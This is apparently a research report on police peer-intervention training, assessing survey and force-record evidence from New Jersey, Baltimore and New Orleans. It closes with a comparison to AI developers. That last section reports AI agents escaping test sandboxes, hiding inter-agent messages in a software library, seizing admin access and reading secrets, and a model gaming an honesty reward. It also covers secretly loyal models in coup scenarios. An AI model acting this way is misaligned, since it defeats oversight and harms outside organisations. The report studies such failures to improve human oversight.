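The changes were small. On each of the first two scales, officers moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary. A change of that size would put an officer with a middling score ahead of about 60 percent of his colleagues if only he had taken the class. On the third scale, he would be ahead of about 56 percent. The last column is calculated from the published averages and test results.

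They are also highly statistically significant, but this means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. With more than 26,000 answers, almost any difference is statistically significant. For example, officers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that misconduct was the job of internal affairs and not something they needed to think about. Even the drop in average agreement from 1.86 to 1.84 was statistically significant.

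The third scale measures how likely respondents think *another* officer in their agency would be to intervene, so a higher score does not mean that they have become more willing to intervene themselves. Expecting colleagues to intervene may still help them, because they then have less reason to think they would be alone in doing so.

About 2,500 fewer officers filled in the second questionnaire than the first. The researchers could confidently match fewer than half of the respondents across the two, so they mainly compared the averages of two overlapping groups. If officers who disliked the class skipped the second questionnaire, the averages would rise even if nobody changed their mind. That probably explains only part of the change. To explain all of the change on the misconduct scale, the missing officers would have had to average about 48 before the class, far below the overall average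 of 57. Results for the matched officers were also largely the same.

The individual questions are more informative than the totals. Agreement with "I will feel like a leader in my police agency if I intervene" rose from 3.38 to 3.70. Officers' comfort with intervening with a higher-ranking colleague rose from 3.84 to 4.08, twice the rise for intervening with a colleague of the same rank. They also became more comfortable accepting correction from a lower-ranking officer (4.02 to 4.21).

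Officers' expectations about the social consequences of intervening hardly changed after the class. Agreement that they might lose friends by intervening was 2.83 both before and after. Agreement that intervening might make colleagues angry fell from 3.06 to 2.98. Agreement that fear of being shunned would keep them quiet rose slightly, from 2.05 to 2.09, although few officers agreed in either survey and one of the two statistical tests found no significant change. Isaza and colleagues say all the significant changes were in the expected direction, which overlooks this increase. The pattern makes sense, because instructors who teach an officer what to say to a colleague cannot promise that the colleague will stay his friend.

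Before the class, 95.1 percent of officers already agreed that all officers have a responsibility to prevent colleagues from using excessive force, so there was little room for improvement. Afterwards, 95.5 percent agreed. Officers who stand by while a colleague beats someone may well agree with that statement too.

Differences between departments were much larger than the effect of the course. After training, officers in Jersey City averaged 62.23 on the misconduct scale and state troopers averaged 54.66, a gap four times the average change during the course. Some agencies may have taught the course better than others, but a single day is unlikely to have created so large a gap. An officer's department probably influences his views more than the course does.

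Although the state required New Jersey's officers to take ABLE, 88 percent were satisfied with it. More than 86 percent were confident in each of seven skills, including PACT, the method for escalating from a question to physical action. Most jurisdictions had only a few people perform the role plays, so many of these officers were confident in a skill they had only watched others practice.

### Interventions that only one side reports

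Before the class, 29.9 percent of New Jersey's officers said they had intervened in the past three months to prevent a colleague's mistake, but only 14.5 percent said a colleague had intervened to prevent one of theirs. The gap was similar for protecting health and wellbeing (20.6 against 8.5 percent). While 7.2 percent said they had intervened to prevent misconduct, 2.2 percent said a colleague had kept them from causing harm or seriously violating policy.

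The percentage of officers who say they corrected a colleague can differ from the percentage who say they were corrected, even if everyone is telling the truth. Suppose that in a department of 100 officers, 30 each correct one colleague, but only 15 officers are corrected, an average of twice each. New or careless officers are probably corrected more often than others.

Supervision should have the opposite effect, since one sergeant corrects many officers and about a quarter of the respondents were sergeants or above. But a sergeant may count these corrections as interventions while the officers see them as ordinary supervision.

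Some officers may not know that anyone intervened. The researchers' definition of intervention included subtle actions, and a good distraction works partly because the officer doesn't recognize it as an intervention. If an officer leaves an argument because his partner says a sergeant needs him, he may never learn that his partner made it up.

Other explanations are less flattering. An officer looks good when he says he prevented a colleague's mistake, but saying that a colleague prevented his means admitting he nearly made one, on a form that asked for his badge number. Even if both officers are honest, one may remember preventing a mistake while the other remembers unwanted advice.

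Researchers could investigate the gap by asking regular partners separately about the same shifts. When only one partner reports an intervention, an interviewer could find out whether the other missed it, forgot it or saw it differently. Until someone does this, the lower figure is the more cautious estimate of how often officers prevent each other's mistakes, because few people would invent a mistake of their own.

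### One and two years later

Isaza and colleagues emailed anonymous follow-up surveys to officers in five counties and the Atlantic City police about one year and two years after most had taken the course. The first survey received 593 replies, a response rate of 8.2 percent, and the second received 213, a rate of 2.9 percent. The table compares these replies with answers that officers in the same counties gave before the class.

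| | Before | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented a colleague's mistake in the past three months | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Prevented a colleague's misconduct | 8% | 4% | 7% |
| Had a colleague prevent their own mistake | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| Used a breathing or other calming technique | 36% | 35% | 46% |
| Average number of nine listed activities | 1.83 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Respondents who were patrol officers | 60% | 41% | 27% |
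| Respondents with 20 or more years in policing | 26% | 42% | 44% |

Self-reported activity fell in the first year and recovered in the second, but the respondents had also changed. At two years, only 45 of those who gave their rank were patrol officers, the group with the most opportunity to see a colleague mistreat someone. The 7 percent who said they had prevented misconduct were about 15 people.

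The recovery also partly reflects what the researchers counted. Three of the nine activities are calming techniques and conversations with colleagues about what provokes an officer or how to intervene with him. The other six are interventions that officers made or received. Adding up only those six gives averages of 0.94 before training, 0.57 after one year and 0.85 after two, which is still below the level before training.

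Isaza and colleagues point out that officers may have had less need to intervene, perhaps because the training had reduced mistakes. This is possible, so a fall in interventions could be a sign of success or failure. In a better questionnaire, researchers would first ask officers whether they had seen something they thought somebody should stop, and then what they had done about it. The researchers could then calculate the share of opportunities that officers took.

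The larger problem is that thousands of officers did not reply. At one year, 55 percent of those who answered the question agreed that ABLE had made them more likely to consider intervening. At two years, 64 percent did. (The report's summary reverses these figures, but the average scores rose, which fits the order given here.) At one year, the officers who agreed numbered 268 out of more than 7,000. Without an assumption about those who did not answer, the true share in those counties could be anywhere from 4 to 97 percent. Both keen officers and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

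Even with a larger response, researchers could not have credited a lasting change to ABLE alone, because New Jersey taught officers to calm dangerous encounters and changed its rules on force in the same period. The National Policing Institute itself classifies the evaluation as non-experimental.

With these limits in mind, the follow-ups raise a doubt about whether officers' confidence was justified. Right after the class, 90 percent were confident that they could notice when a colleague needed an intervention, and about the same share were confident at one and two years. Confidence in using PACT fell only from 90 to 82 percent. Yet 85 percent of respondents at one year, and 76 percent at two, said they had used PACT never or about once a month in the past 60 days, so most had little chance to test their confidence.

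Supervisors seem to have approved of the training more than they reinforced it. In both the one-year and two-year surveys, 79 percent of respondents said their immediate supervisor supported the use of ABLE. But 49 percent at one year and 46 percent at two said their supervisor never reinforced it or did so about once a month. The share who reported reinforcement at least weekly was 21 percent at one year and 31 percent at two.

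Supervisors who reinforced ABLE usually did so in conversation or when reviewing an incident. Only about a quarter of respondents with such supervisors said it happened at roll call, where a one-minute reminder would reach the whole shift. Many respondents at two years were supervisors themselves, so their answers may not describe what patrol officers hear.

### What officers say and what they do

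An officer who has just finished an eight-hour course on intervening knows which answers the course favors. People tend to give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. The New Jersey questionnaire made this easy because Isaza and colleagues, who developed it with Georgetown University, based some questions on the ABLE curriculum. An officer may therefore agree because he listened to the course, even if it didn't persuade him.

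Asking for badge numbers made the problem worse, because an officer may hesitate to admit under his own number that he would let a sergeant break the rules. The researchers asked for the numbers so they could follow individuals from one questionnaire to the next. They could get a rough idea of how this affected the answers by comparing officers who gave a number with those who left it blank. Future studies could let officers choose a private code, which would link their answers without identifying them.

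Even sincere officers may overestimate their readiness to intervene, just as students overestimated how likely they were to refuse when they imagined being asked to recruit friends for a harmful study. The students hadn't been trained to refuse, but the Baltimore officers who said they were ready to confront a supervisor were also imagining it, in a classroom, without an angry supervisor in front of them.

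Surveys are better evidence that a program has failed than that it has worked. If officers had called ABLE useless, or had said even on a survey that they wouldn't correct a superior, a department could have concluded that the course needed changing before anyone studied how officers behaved on duty. Admissions of doubt are also easier to believe than claims of courage, because officers gain little by making them. In Baltimore, a third of officers did not express confidence about dealing with a hung-over supervisor, even though they had just spent a day learning how to intervene.

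## Whether training reduces force and complaints

Peer-intervention training is meant to protect people from harm, so officers' confidence after a class matters only if it changes what they do on duty. Researchers have looked for such a change in official records of force, injuries and complaints. In Baltimore and New Jersey, the places they have studied most closely, they found no clear drop they could attribute to the training. But even a successful program might prevent too few incidents to show up in these totals.

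### New Orleans before and after EPIC

EPIC's reputation is based largely on its record in New Orleans. Aronie and Lopez wrote in 2017 that use of force had fallen there, and Aronie told BINJ in 2020 that public complaints of misconduct had also declined since the department introduced EPIC. Both claims may be true even if EPIC caused neither decline.

The consent decree brought many other reforms at the same time, so before-and-after figures cannot show what EPIC contributed. If force fell after EPIC began, EPIC might have caused all of the decline or none of it, and force might already have been falling. Lisa Kurtz, who helped run EPIC, told BINJ that the course was not enough by itself and that programs on subjects such as implicit bias mattered too. If she is right, those programs may have contributed to any decline.

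Complaint counts are even harder to interpret. They may fall because officers behave better, or because residents no longer expect anyone to listen. They may also rise after a good reform that makes complaining easier.

New Orleans could have learned more by training some districts a year before others. If force had fallen sooner in the districts trained first, citywide reforms could not have explained the difference. But the department wanted every officer to know the program, so it soon had few untrained officers to compare with trained ones.

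Aronie also told BINJ that there was "plenty of anecdotal evidence" for EPIC. Stories such as Sergeant Luster's, about the young officer who stopped him from fighting a handcuffed man, are good evidence that interventions happen, but they can't show how often officers fail to intervene, because those officers rarely tell reporters about it. Matthew Nesvet, the anthropologist who questioned Aronie's independence, called for more peer-reviewed research.

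### Baltimore's monthly records

Baltimore's evaluators had better data. The Police Foundation's *Part 2*, the sequel to its survey of officers, counted complaints, uses of force and referrals of officers for help in each month from January 2017 to December 2021. Officers took the EPIC course between November 2020 and April 2021.

The researchers used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and checks whether later months depart from it. A model of this kind can be written as:

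*incidents in a month* = *a* + *b* × (months since January 2017) + *c* × (1 once training has begun, otherwise 0) + *d* × (months since training began) + other influences

The number *b* is the trend before the training, *c* is any sudden jump or drop when it began, and *d* is any change in the trend afterwards. If EPIC worked, *c* or *d* should be negative for force and complaints. The other influences included arrests, serious crime, calls for service, staffing, COVID cases and the murder of George Floyd. The model also accounted for neighboring months tending to be similar.

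Complaints fell until April 2020 and then began to rise. The researchers found no evidence that EPIC slowed or reversed the rise, though complaints remained well below their pre-pandemic level. Use of force fell throughout the period, but no faster after the training than the earlier trend predicted. A simple comparison of force before and after EPIC would have made the training look successful, and the New Orleans figures can mislead in the same way.

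Baltimore refers some officers for "early intervention" and others for "support and guidance" to deal with small problems before they grow. Early-intervention referrals began to rise after the training, but the change was not statistically significant. Support-and-guidance referrals also increased, mostly before the training. Even a clear increase would have been ambiguous, because it could mean either that officers were noticing colleagues' problems sooner or that their colleagues were having more problems.

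The Police Foundation urges caution about these results. The pandemic and the 2020 protests happened so close to the training that they may have hidden an effect. The researchers also had no similar city without EPIC for comparison, so they could not tell whether complaints would have risen further without the course.

The timing also made an effect harder to find. The model counts all 14 months from November 2020 as "after" the training, but the department was still teaching the course for the first six, so only eight months of data come from a fully trained department. The study therefore does not support the claim that EPIC reduces force, but it is too weak to show that EPIC has no effect.

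The researchers also found that when Baltimore had more officers, it recorded less force but more complaints, so the two outcomes are not interchangeable. They suggest that overworked officers may be worse at calming people down, and that more officers on the street have more contact with residents who might complain.

### New Jersey after the mandate

In the second of their three New Jersey reports, Isaza and colleagues studied what officers did in the field. Officers in the state filed 15,011 force reports in 2021 and 17,791 in 2024, an increase of 18.5 percent. Most officers took ABLE between late 2021 and late 2022, so reported force rose both during and after the training.

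Readers are most likely to see the figure of a 9.5 percent increase. Isaza (2025), in *Evaluating the Implementation and Impact of Statewide Use of Force Reform*, describes it as the change from 2021 to 2024. In the full report, however, it is a statistical estimate that compares 2022 with 2023, the first year with both the training and the new force policy in place. The increase was statistically significant, but every agency enters the "after" period on the same day, so there is no comparison group for estimating what would have happened without the reforms.

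New Jersey's police were also busier. The table covers the 436 agencies that supplied complete records, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Year | Force reports | Arrests for serious crimes | Serious crimes | Force reports per 100 such arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16,247 | 28,267 | 130,483 | 57 |
| 2019 | 14,887 | 28,413 | 124,300 | 52 |
| 2020 | 8,486 | 22,924 | 109,565 | 37 |
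| 2021 | 14,484 | 19,822 | 109,738 | 73 |
| 2022 | 15,738 | 23,701 | 136,883 | 66 |
| 2023 | 17,064 | 27,676 | 147,456 | 62 |

From 2022 to 2023, force reports in these agencies rose by 8 percent, serious crimes by 8 percent and arrests by 17 percent. (Isaza and colleagues report 15.8 percent for arrests, but their counts give 16.8.) Force reports per arrest therefore fell in both years after 2021. This is only weak support for ABLE, because the ratio was even lower before the reforms and would also fall if police made more arrests that needed no force. The table mainly weakens the claim that the training backfired.

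To test whether the training itself had an effect, the researchers compared each of 519 agencies with itself over equal periods before and after its county had trained 80 percent of its officers. Counties reached that point at different times, so agencies in counties that had not yet reached it could serve as a comparison. Estimated use of force was 1 percent higher in the six months after ABLE than in the six months before, 4 percent higher over nine months and 6 percent higher over a year, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The margin of error for the one-year estimate runs from a fall of about 4.5 percent to a rise of 17 percent. If the model is right, ABLE was not followed by a large statewide fall in force, though a small one remains possible.

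Reports of force against Hispanic people rose significantly, by about 24 percent, in the year after ABLE. Isaza and colleagues point out that these reports climbed steadily over several years instead of jumping when the training began, which suggests another cause.

The researchers could also run an interrupted time series, like Baltimore's, for 27 agencies. After ABLE, 19 showed no significant change, six showed an increase and two showed a decrease. In 27 tests, one or two results will probably look significant by chance, so the researchers also applied a much stricter threshold. They list three agencies as meeting it, but one, Lawrence Township, misses it by a wide margin. The other two are the Bergen County Sheriff's Office, which had a clear decrease, and West Orange, which had a clear increase.

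Nearly three-quarters of New Jersey's agencies recorded too little force for the researchers to detect a change. Many of the others had unusable historical data because their numbers shifted abruptly when the state moved to a single online reporting system in October 2020. Trenton's police went from 1,100 use-of-force reports in 2019 to 350 in 2021. Isaza and colleagues attribute such shifts mainly to the change in counting. If Trenton had trained its officers the month the system changed, it might have wrongly credited the training for the drop.

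### Injuries and complaints in New Jersey

The injury figures are more worrying than the force totals. Between 2021 and 2024, the number of people hurt when officers used force on them rose 44 percent, from 2,853 to 4,120, more than twice the increase in force reports. Isaza and colleagues conclude that injuries rose in proportion to force, but their formal test compares only 2022 and 2023. In that comparison, injuries to members of the public rose by an estimated 21.5 percent and injuries to officers by 15.4 percent. Neither increase differed significantly from the 9.5 percent rise in force.

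Officers may have been using more dangerous force. They may also have been recording injuries more carefully, since the new policy required them to get medical help for anyone they had used force on. The records didn't describe the type of force reliably enough for the researchers to measure its severity. This is a serious gap for judging ABLE, because if an officer persuades a colleague to let go of someone's neck and hold his arm instead, the officer has prevented harm, but the incident would still be reported as a use of force.

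Civilian complaints of improper force fell from 867 in 2022 to 789 in 2023, while the use of force was rising. Investigators upheld only 19 of the 2,504 such complaints made from 2021 to 2023, far too few to judge the program by.

The most favorable evidence for ABLE comes from a comparison by Isaza and colleagues, who scored counties from 1 to 3 on how closely they had followed the course's design. Counties that taught the full eight hours without changes scored 3, and those that cut the hours scored 1. Among agencies with few injuries, each extra point was associated with about two fewer injured members of the public. Among agencies with little force, each extra point was associated with about 11 fewer force reports. The researchers found no significant association for either outcome among agencies with moderate or high numbers.

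The estimates don't establish that ABLE works in quiet departments but fails in busy ones. Each extra point was associated with about 12 fewer force reports in the middle group and about 28 fewer in the upper group. Both differences were larger than the one in quiet departments, but they were estimated less precisely.

These results also don't establish that faithful teaching prevented any injuries. Agencies with few injuries after the training had also had few before it, and a quiet department can more easily spare its officers for a whole day. Isaza and colleagues decline to draw a causal conclusion. They also had only 21 county scores to explain differences among hundreds of agencies, so a few unusual counties could have strongly influenced the result. A better analysis would compare the change in injuries between counties that taught the course well and those that taught it less well.

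### Why ABLE's effect cannot be isolated in New Jersey

Even a clear fall in force in New Jersey would not have shown that ABLE worked. The same officers took ICAT, the course in calming dangerous encounters, at about the same time. The new force policy, which took effect on December 31, 2021, while the training was still under way, also required officers to intervene. An officer who stopped a colleague in 2023 might have been following the training, the policy or both.

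Over a full year, force was 6 percent higher after ABLE and 7 percent higher after ICAT. These estimates are similar because they compare nearly the same months. In Camden, the estimates ranged from a 10 percent fall after ABLE, with a very wide margin of error, to a 60 percent rise after ICAT. The same department received both courses, so the gap probably reflects the dates chosen for the comparison more than anything officers learned.

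If force had fallen, the ICAT de-escalation training would have been a serious alternative explanation. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on Camden that linked de-escalation training to a 40 percent drop in force across the department but found no effect on individual trained officers. According to the review, two later randomized trials of de-escalation training had similar results.

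New Jersey could have separated the effects of the two courses with little extra effort. Its counties already trained at different times, so the state could have randomly chosen which counties began with ABLE and which with ICAT, then waited several months before giving each group the other course. During those months, researchers could have measured each course's effect with both groups under the same statewide policy.

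### What randomized trials can add

A Georgetown University trial of ABLE, which the university lists as in progress, should avoid several of these problems. Researchers are randomly assigning clusters of officers to training or no training, and will combine official records with surveys taken before and after the course. They are also adding another police department so that the results don't depend on one city.

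Assigning groups instead of individuals makes sense when testing this training. If half the officers on a shift took ABLE, a trained officer might stop an untrained partner from hitting someone. The benefit would appear in the untrained partner's record, making the course look less effective than it was. Keeping coworkers in the same group reduces this problem, though officers from different groups may still meet at a large incident.

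Assigning officers to training in groups makes the result less precise, because officers who work together share supervisors and neighborhoods and tend to behave alike. Statisticians estimate that such a trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many officers to be as precise as one that assigns individuals, where *m* is the number of officers in a group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. In groups of 25 with a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the trial would need 2.2 times as many officers.

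A trial inside one department also tests the class more than the whole program. If a chief bans retaliation, the ban protects trained and untrained officers alike, so comparing the two groups will not measure its effect. A reminder word also works best when everybody knows it, and during the trial some officers are still untrained. The trial could therefore understate what a department gains by adopting the full ABLE program.

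Jefferys and colleagues, at the American Institutes for Research, pooled 18 studies of police reforms meant to reduce force or complaints. Half of the studies were randomized trials, and more than half dealt with body-worn cameras. On average, force was 11 percent lower and complaints 18 percent lower with the reforms than without them, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers estimate that a future reform of this kind could plausibly reduce force by as much as 35 percent or increase it by as much as 22 percent.

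In two trials where officers or departments had chosen to take part, force and complaints were 31 percent lower. In ten studies of compulsory reforms, the reported difference was 0.1 percent. A misprint may exaggerate this gap. The margin of error for the compulsory reforms runs from a 27 percent fall to a 16 percent rise, which would normally put the estimate at a fall of about 8 percent. Jefferys and colleagues also say that the two groups do not differ significantly.

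Training may still work better on officers who want it. In New Jersey, neither officers nor their chiefs had a choice about ABLE. Most departments elsewhere have joined voluntarily, but a chief who volunteers usually sends every officer to the class, including those who would never have signed up. Researchers would learn more by recording separately whether the chief chose the program and whether each officer did.

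The closest experimental evidence on teaching people to intervene comes from schools and universities. *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents and college students* (2019), a Campbell Collaboration review by Heather Hensman Kettrey and colleagues, combined 27 studies, most of them randomized trials. Students who had taken the programs reported intervening more often over the next few months than students who had not. The difference had faded by six months, and the review found no evidence that participants committed fewer assaults.

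The result gives some support to the idea that intervention can be taught, and it is stronger evidence than an end-of-class survey because the study had a comparison group. It also suggests that ABLE's yearly refreshers, which New Jersey left out, may be necessary and perhaps too infrequent. The lack of an effect on assaults is weaker evidence against the program than it sounds, because a program that teaches bystanders to stop other people should be judged by how many assaults happen around them. But the students reported their own interventions, and a student who confronts someone at a party doesn't have to rely on that person for backup later, as a police officer who confronts a colleague might.

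### How large an effect to expect

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why official records may miss a real improvement. Suppose officers are about to use wrongful force 100 times. To prevent an incident, a colleague has to be there, recognize the wrong in time, act and succeed.

| Step | Chance before training | Incidents left at this step | Chance after training | Incidents left at this step |
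|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague is present | 60% | 60 | 60% | 60 |
| He recognizes the wrong in time | 50% | 30 | 50% | 30 |
| He acts | 40% | 12 | 60% | 18 |
| He succeeds | 50% | 6 | 50% | 9 |

Suppose that before the training, colleagues prevent 6 of every 100 potential incidents and 94 take place. If the training makes officers 50 percent more likely to act, which would be a large effect for a one-day class, colleagues prevent 9 and 91 take place. The number of incidents that could appear in the records falls by only about 3 percent.

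Improving several steps at once helps more. If training raised the rates of recognition, action and success to 60 percent each, colleagues would prevent 13 incidents instead of six, and the number of recorded incidents would fall by about 7 percent. Peer intervention could not prevent the 40 incidents in which no colleague is present.

A second illustrative calculation gives the number of incidents a department would need to detect such a change. It assumes that incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, so that the count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. It also uses the customary standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For two periods of equal length, the number of incidents needed in the earlier one is roughly:

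*N* = 7.85 × (1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)²

Here *r* is the later count divided by the earlier one, so a 20 percent fall makes *r* equal to 0.8.

| Fall in incidents | Incidents needed in the earlier period |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 350 |
| 7% (all three steps improve) | about 2,800 |
| 3% (only willingness to act improves) | about 15,000 |

The last row uses the unrounded fall of 3.2 percent. An agency with 42 force reports a year, about the minimum that Isaza and colleagues required for their time series, would need more than eight years of earlier records to detect even a 20 percent fall. Police across New Jersey file about 15,000 to 18,000 reports a year. That seems just enough to detect a 3 percent fall, but force there rose by 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, which would hide an effect of that size.

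Real counts also vary more than the formula assumes. In New Jersey, each officer who uses force files a separate report, so a single struggle can produce four reports that are not independent of one another. Busy weekends, new commanders and changes in crime add further variation.

A larger difficulty is that official totals include lawful force, which a colleague has no reason to stop. Suppose one report in ten involves wrongful force, a share also invented for this example. A 3 percent fall in wrongful force would then reduce the total by only 0.3 percent, and detecting it would take about 1.5 million reports in the earlier period, or nearly 90 years of New Jersey's reports. Any realistic share would make the effect harder to see in the total.

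The calculation leaves out deterrence, which would add to the effect. An officer who expects his partner to object may not use force in the first place. If that expectation kept officers from starting just five of the original 100 incidents, the fall would grow from 3 to about 8 percent, and a department would need about 2,300 earlier incidents to detect it. Deterrence would also affect officers working alone if it changed their habits. Research in London suggests that misconduct spreads among colleagues, so preventing one incident might prevent others later.

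Recorded force could rise even as actual force fell if trained officers persuaded colleagues to report force they would otherwise have left out.

### Measuring interventions directly

Researchers would learn more by watching what officers do when a colleague commits misconduct. Isaza and colleagues recommend having trained viewers watch body-camera footage from a sample of encounters and record any use of the techniques that ABLE and ICAT teach, along with changes in the situations officers face.

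For peer intervention, the sample should consist of encounters with at least two officers. Viewers who do not know which officers have taken ABLE could record the following:

- whether an officer did something a colleague should have stopped, judged by a written standard
- whether a colleague was close enough to see it and act
- what the colleague said or did, and how many seconds he took
- whether the other officer changed his behavior, and what happened to the person in front of him

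The result would be a rate of intervention per opportunity, which departments can't get from force totals or officer surveys. The same data would also show where interventions fail. If colleagues speak up but are ignored, a department should spend more time teaching officers to accept correction. If colleagues say nothing, it should re-examine whether rank or fear of retaliation is keeping them silent.

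This method needs far fewer incidents than a comparison of totals. In the illustrative example, a colleague who is present intervenes in 20 percent of wrongful incidents before the training and 30 percent after. By the same statistical standards as above, researchers could detect that change with about 290 such incidents from each period, instead of 15,000.

Finding those incidents would take work, because most footage contains nothing that anyone should stop. Researchers could concentrate on encounters that led to force, an injury or a complaint, but that would miss many of the best interventions, which prevent all three. They would also need to review some ordinary arrests and traffic stops. Jefferys and colleagues see promise in software that processes footage automatically. It could search for shouting, a person saying he can't breathe, or a department's reminder word, and people could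 then judge the clips it finds.

Camera footage can also miss interventions. Officers have some discretion over when to switch their cameras on, and a hand on a partner's back may be out of view. People reviewing the footage may see a threat more clearly than the officer could at the time, or miss one that he saw. Having two people code each clip independently would show how often reviewers disagree, and unannounced training exercises could provide situations in which the right response is known.

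Researchers could also use narrower outcomes that peer intervention is likely to affect. They could measure how long officers leave a handcuffed person face-down, how soon someone checks an injured person, and how often a calmer officer takes over an argument. They could count injuries that happen after a person is handcuffed, when there is less reason for force and usually more time for a colleague to speak up. A department that trains its districts in random order could compare these measures between districts that have been trained and those not yet trained.

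## How far AI developers resemble police departments

An officer who stops a beating can see the person getting hurt, whereas an insider at an AI developer (an employee or contractor with direct knowledge of its models and decisions) more often sees a choice that might hurt somebody later. This difference affects when an insider can intervene, what they can say, and whether anyone will agree that they were right.

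### What an insider might need to stop

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Friday, but a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon hasn't finished. A manager proposes publishing an earlier version's result as if it applied to the new model. A colleague who objects before publication is intervening, while one who tells a regulator a week later is reporting. The objection is easy to state because whether the test covered the new model is a question of fact. Objecting to a test that ran for two days instead of ten would be harder, because experts may disagree about how much testing is enough.

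An insider may also need to keep an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks with software tools, from getting access it should not have, and the decision that gives it access can look trivial. OpenAI explains in its technical report on a 2026 incident that it had given many test runs the same login for an internal software library called Artifactory. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the library to turn that login into administrator rights. Reuters' sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its tools. A colleague reviewing such a change could ask what the agent will be able to reach.

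A missing safeguard is harder to recognize as wrong, because developers sometimes switch safeguards off for good reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic remove the filters that block hacking requests when they measure how well a model can hack. An engineer who finds a filter off may be looking at an authorized test, a mistake, or a shortcut taken to meet a deadline. Such gaps can last for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes filters that did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. That doesn't mean anyone switched them off to save time, but anyone who knew they were off had eleven months to ask about them.

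The gravest case comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One risk it describes is that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An executive might, for example, order staff to train a model that appears to serve its users but secretly favors him. Anyone who understood the order would know it was wrong. But the executive could divide the work, asking one person to write training examples, another to run the training and a third to drop a test that might expose the result.

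Peer intervention is poorly suited to stopping planned misconduct, as the robberies by Baltimore's Gun Trace Task Force showed. If an executive at an AI developer planned misconduct and ordered staff to carry it out, a researcher who objected might persuade the colleagues who would have to do the work. The researcher would probably not change the executive's mind, and so would also have to refuse the order and report it.

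### What employees noticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Around May 26, an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using Artifactory as a message board to communicate with other agents. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

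On July 5, after the agents' activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. On July 19, agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud, and they read 956 stored secrets in all, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

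The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). WIRED could not find out why employees who did know seem not to have told them. When it asked, a spokesperson repeated that, in hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier. The employees may have kept quiet, told the wrong person, or thought that an odd message in a software library wasn't worth mentioning.

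Another warning did reach senior executives. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed them months before the breakout to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. They spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

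These warnings failed at different points. What the team learned in May did not reach the people who needed it in July. The on-call staff in June knew that something unusual was happening but judged it tolerable, perhaps because the test had asked the agents to break into systems. The two employees who wrote to executives did roughly what ABLE teaches by raising a problem with their superiors before any harm had occurred, but the executives overruled them. None of these cases provides evidence that a lack of courage was the main problem. However, a company's report would probably not mention an employee who saw something and was afraid to speak up.

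OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause an activity if an automated monitor raises a severe alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to continue, whereas on June 27 it would have fallen on whoever wanted to stop the test. A junior engineer who is unsure therefore no longer has to prove that a senior colleague's test is dangerous. Extending the same rule to concerns that employees raise themselves would help.

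At Anthropic, no employee is known to have noticed the comparable incidents as they happened. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside partner had left the connection open. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor the partner knew until July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic also says its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehavior this severe.

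Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it began the review, and identified all three incidents the next day. In a letter to the company, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The speed of the review supports this criticism, since it shows that the evidence was available to anyone who looked. Training people to confront colleagues would have done little here, because they did not know anything was wrong. They needed somebody to check the internet connection before the tests began, or to read more of the records afterwards.

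Anthropic's staff did catch other problems. In February, they noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company threw away three days of training and fixed the exercises responsible. In April, it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the exercises. These decisions show that a developer can stop valuable work in response to a warning, though Anthropic does not say whether anyone had to argue for stopping.

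In other cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed automated warnings about faulty exercises as false alarms, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The company was producing new exercises faster than it could check them. A reviewer with a long queue has an incentive to believe the next warning is probably false, even without pressure from a superior.

### Two kinds of workplace

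The table compares a police officer who sees a colleague use force with an insider who sees a colleague take a dangerous risk. The entries are generalizations, and some insiders face problems as clear and urgent as a beating.

| | Police officer | Insider at an AI developer | Consequence for the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the witness sees | A blow, or a person who can't breathe | A setting, a log or a missing test result | Has to find out whether anything is wrong |
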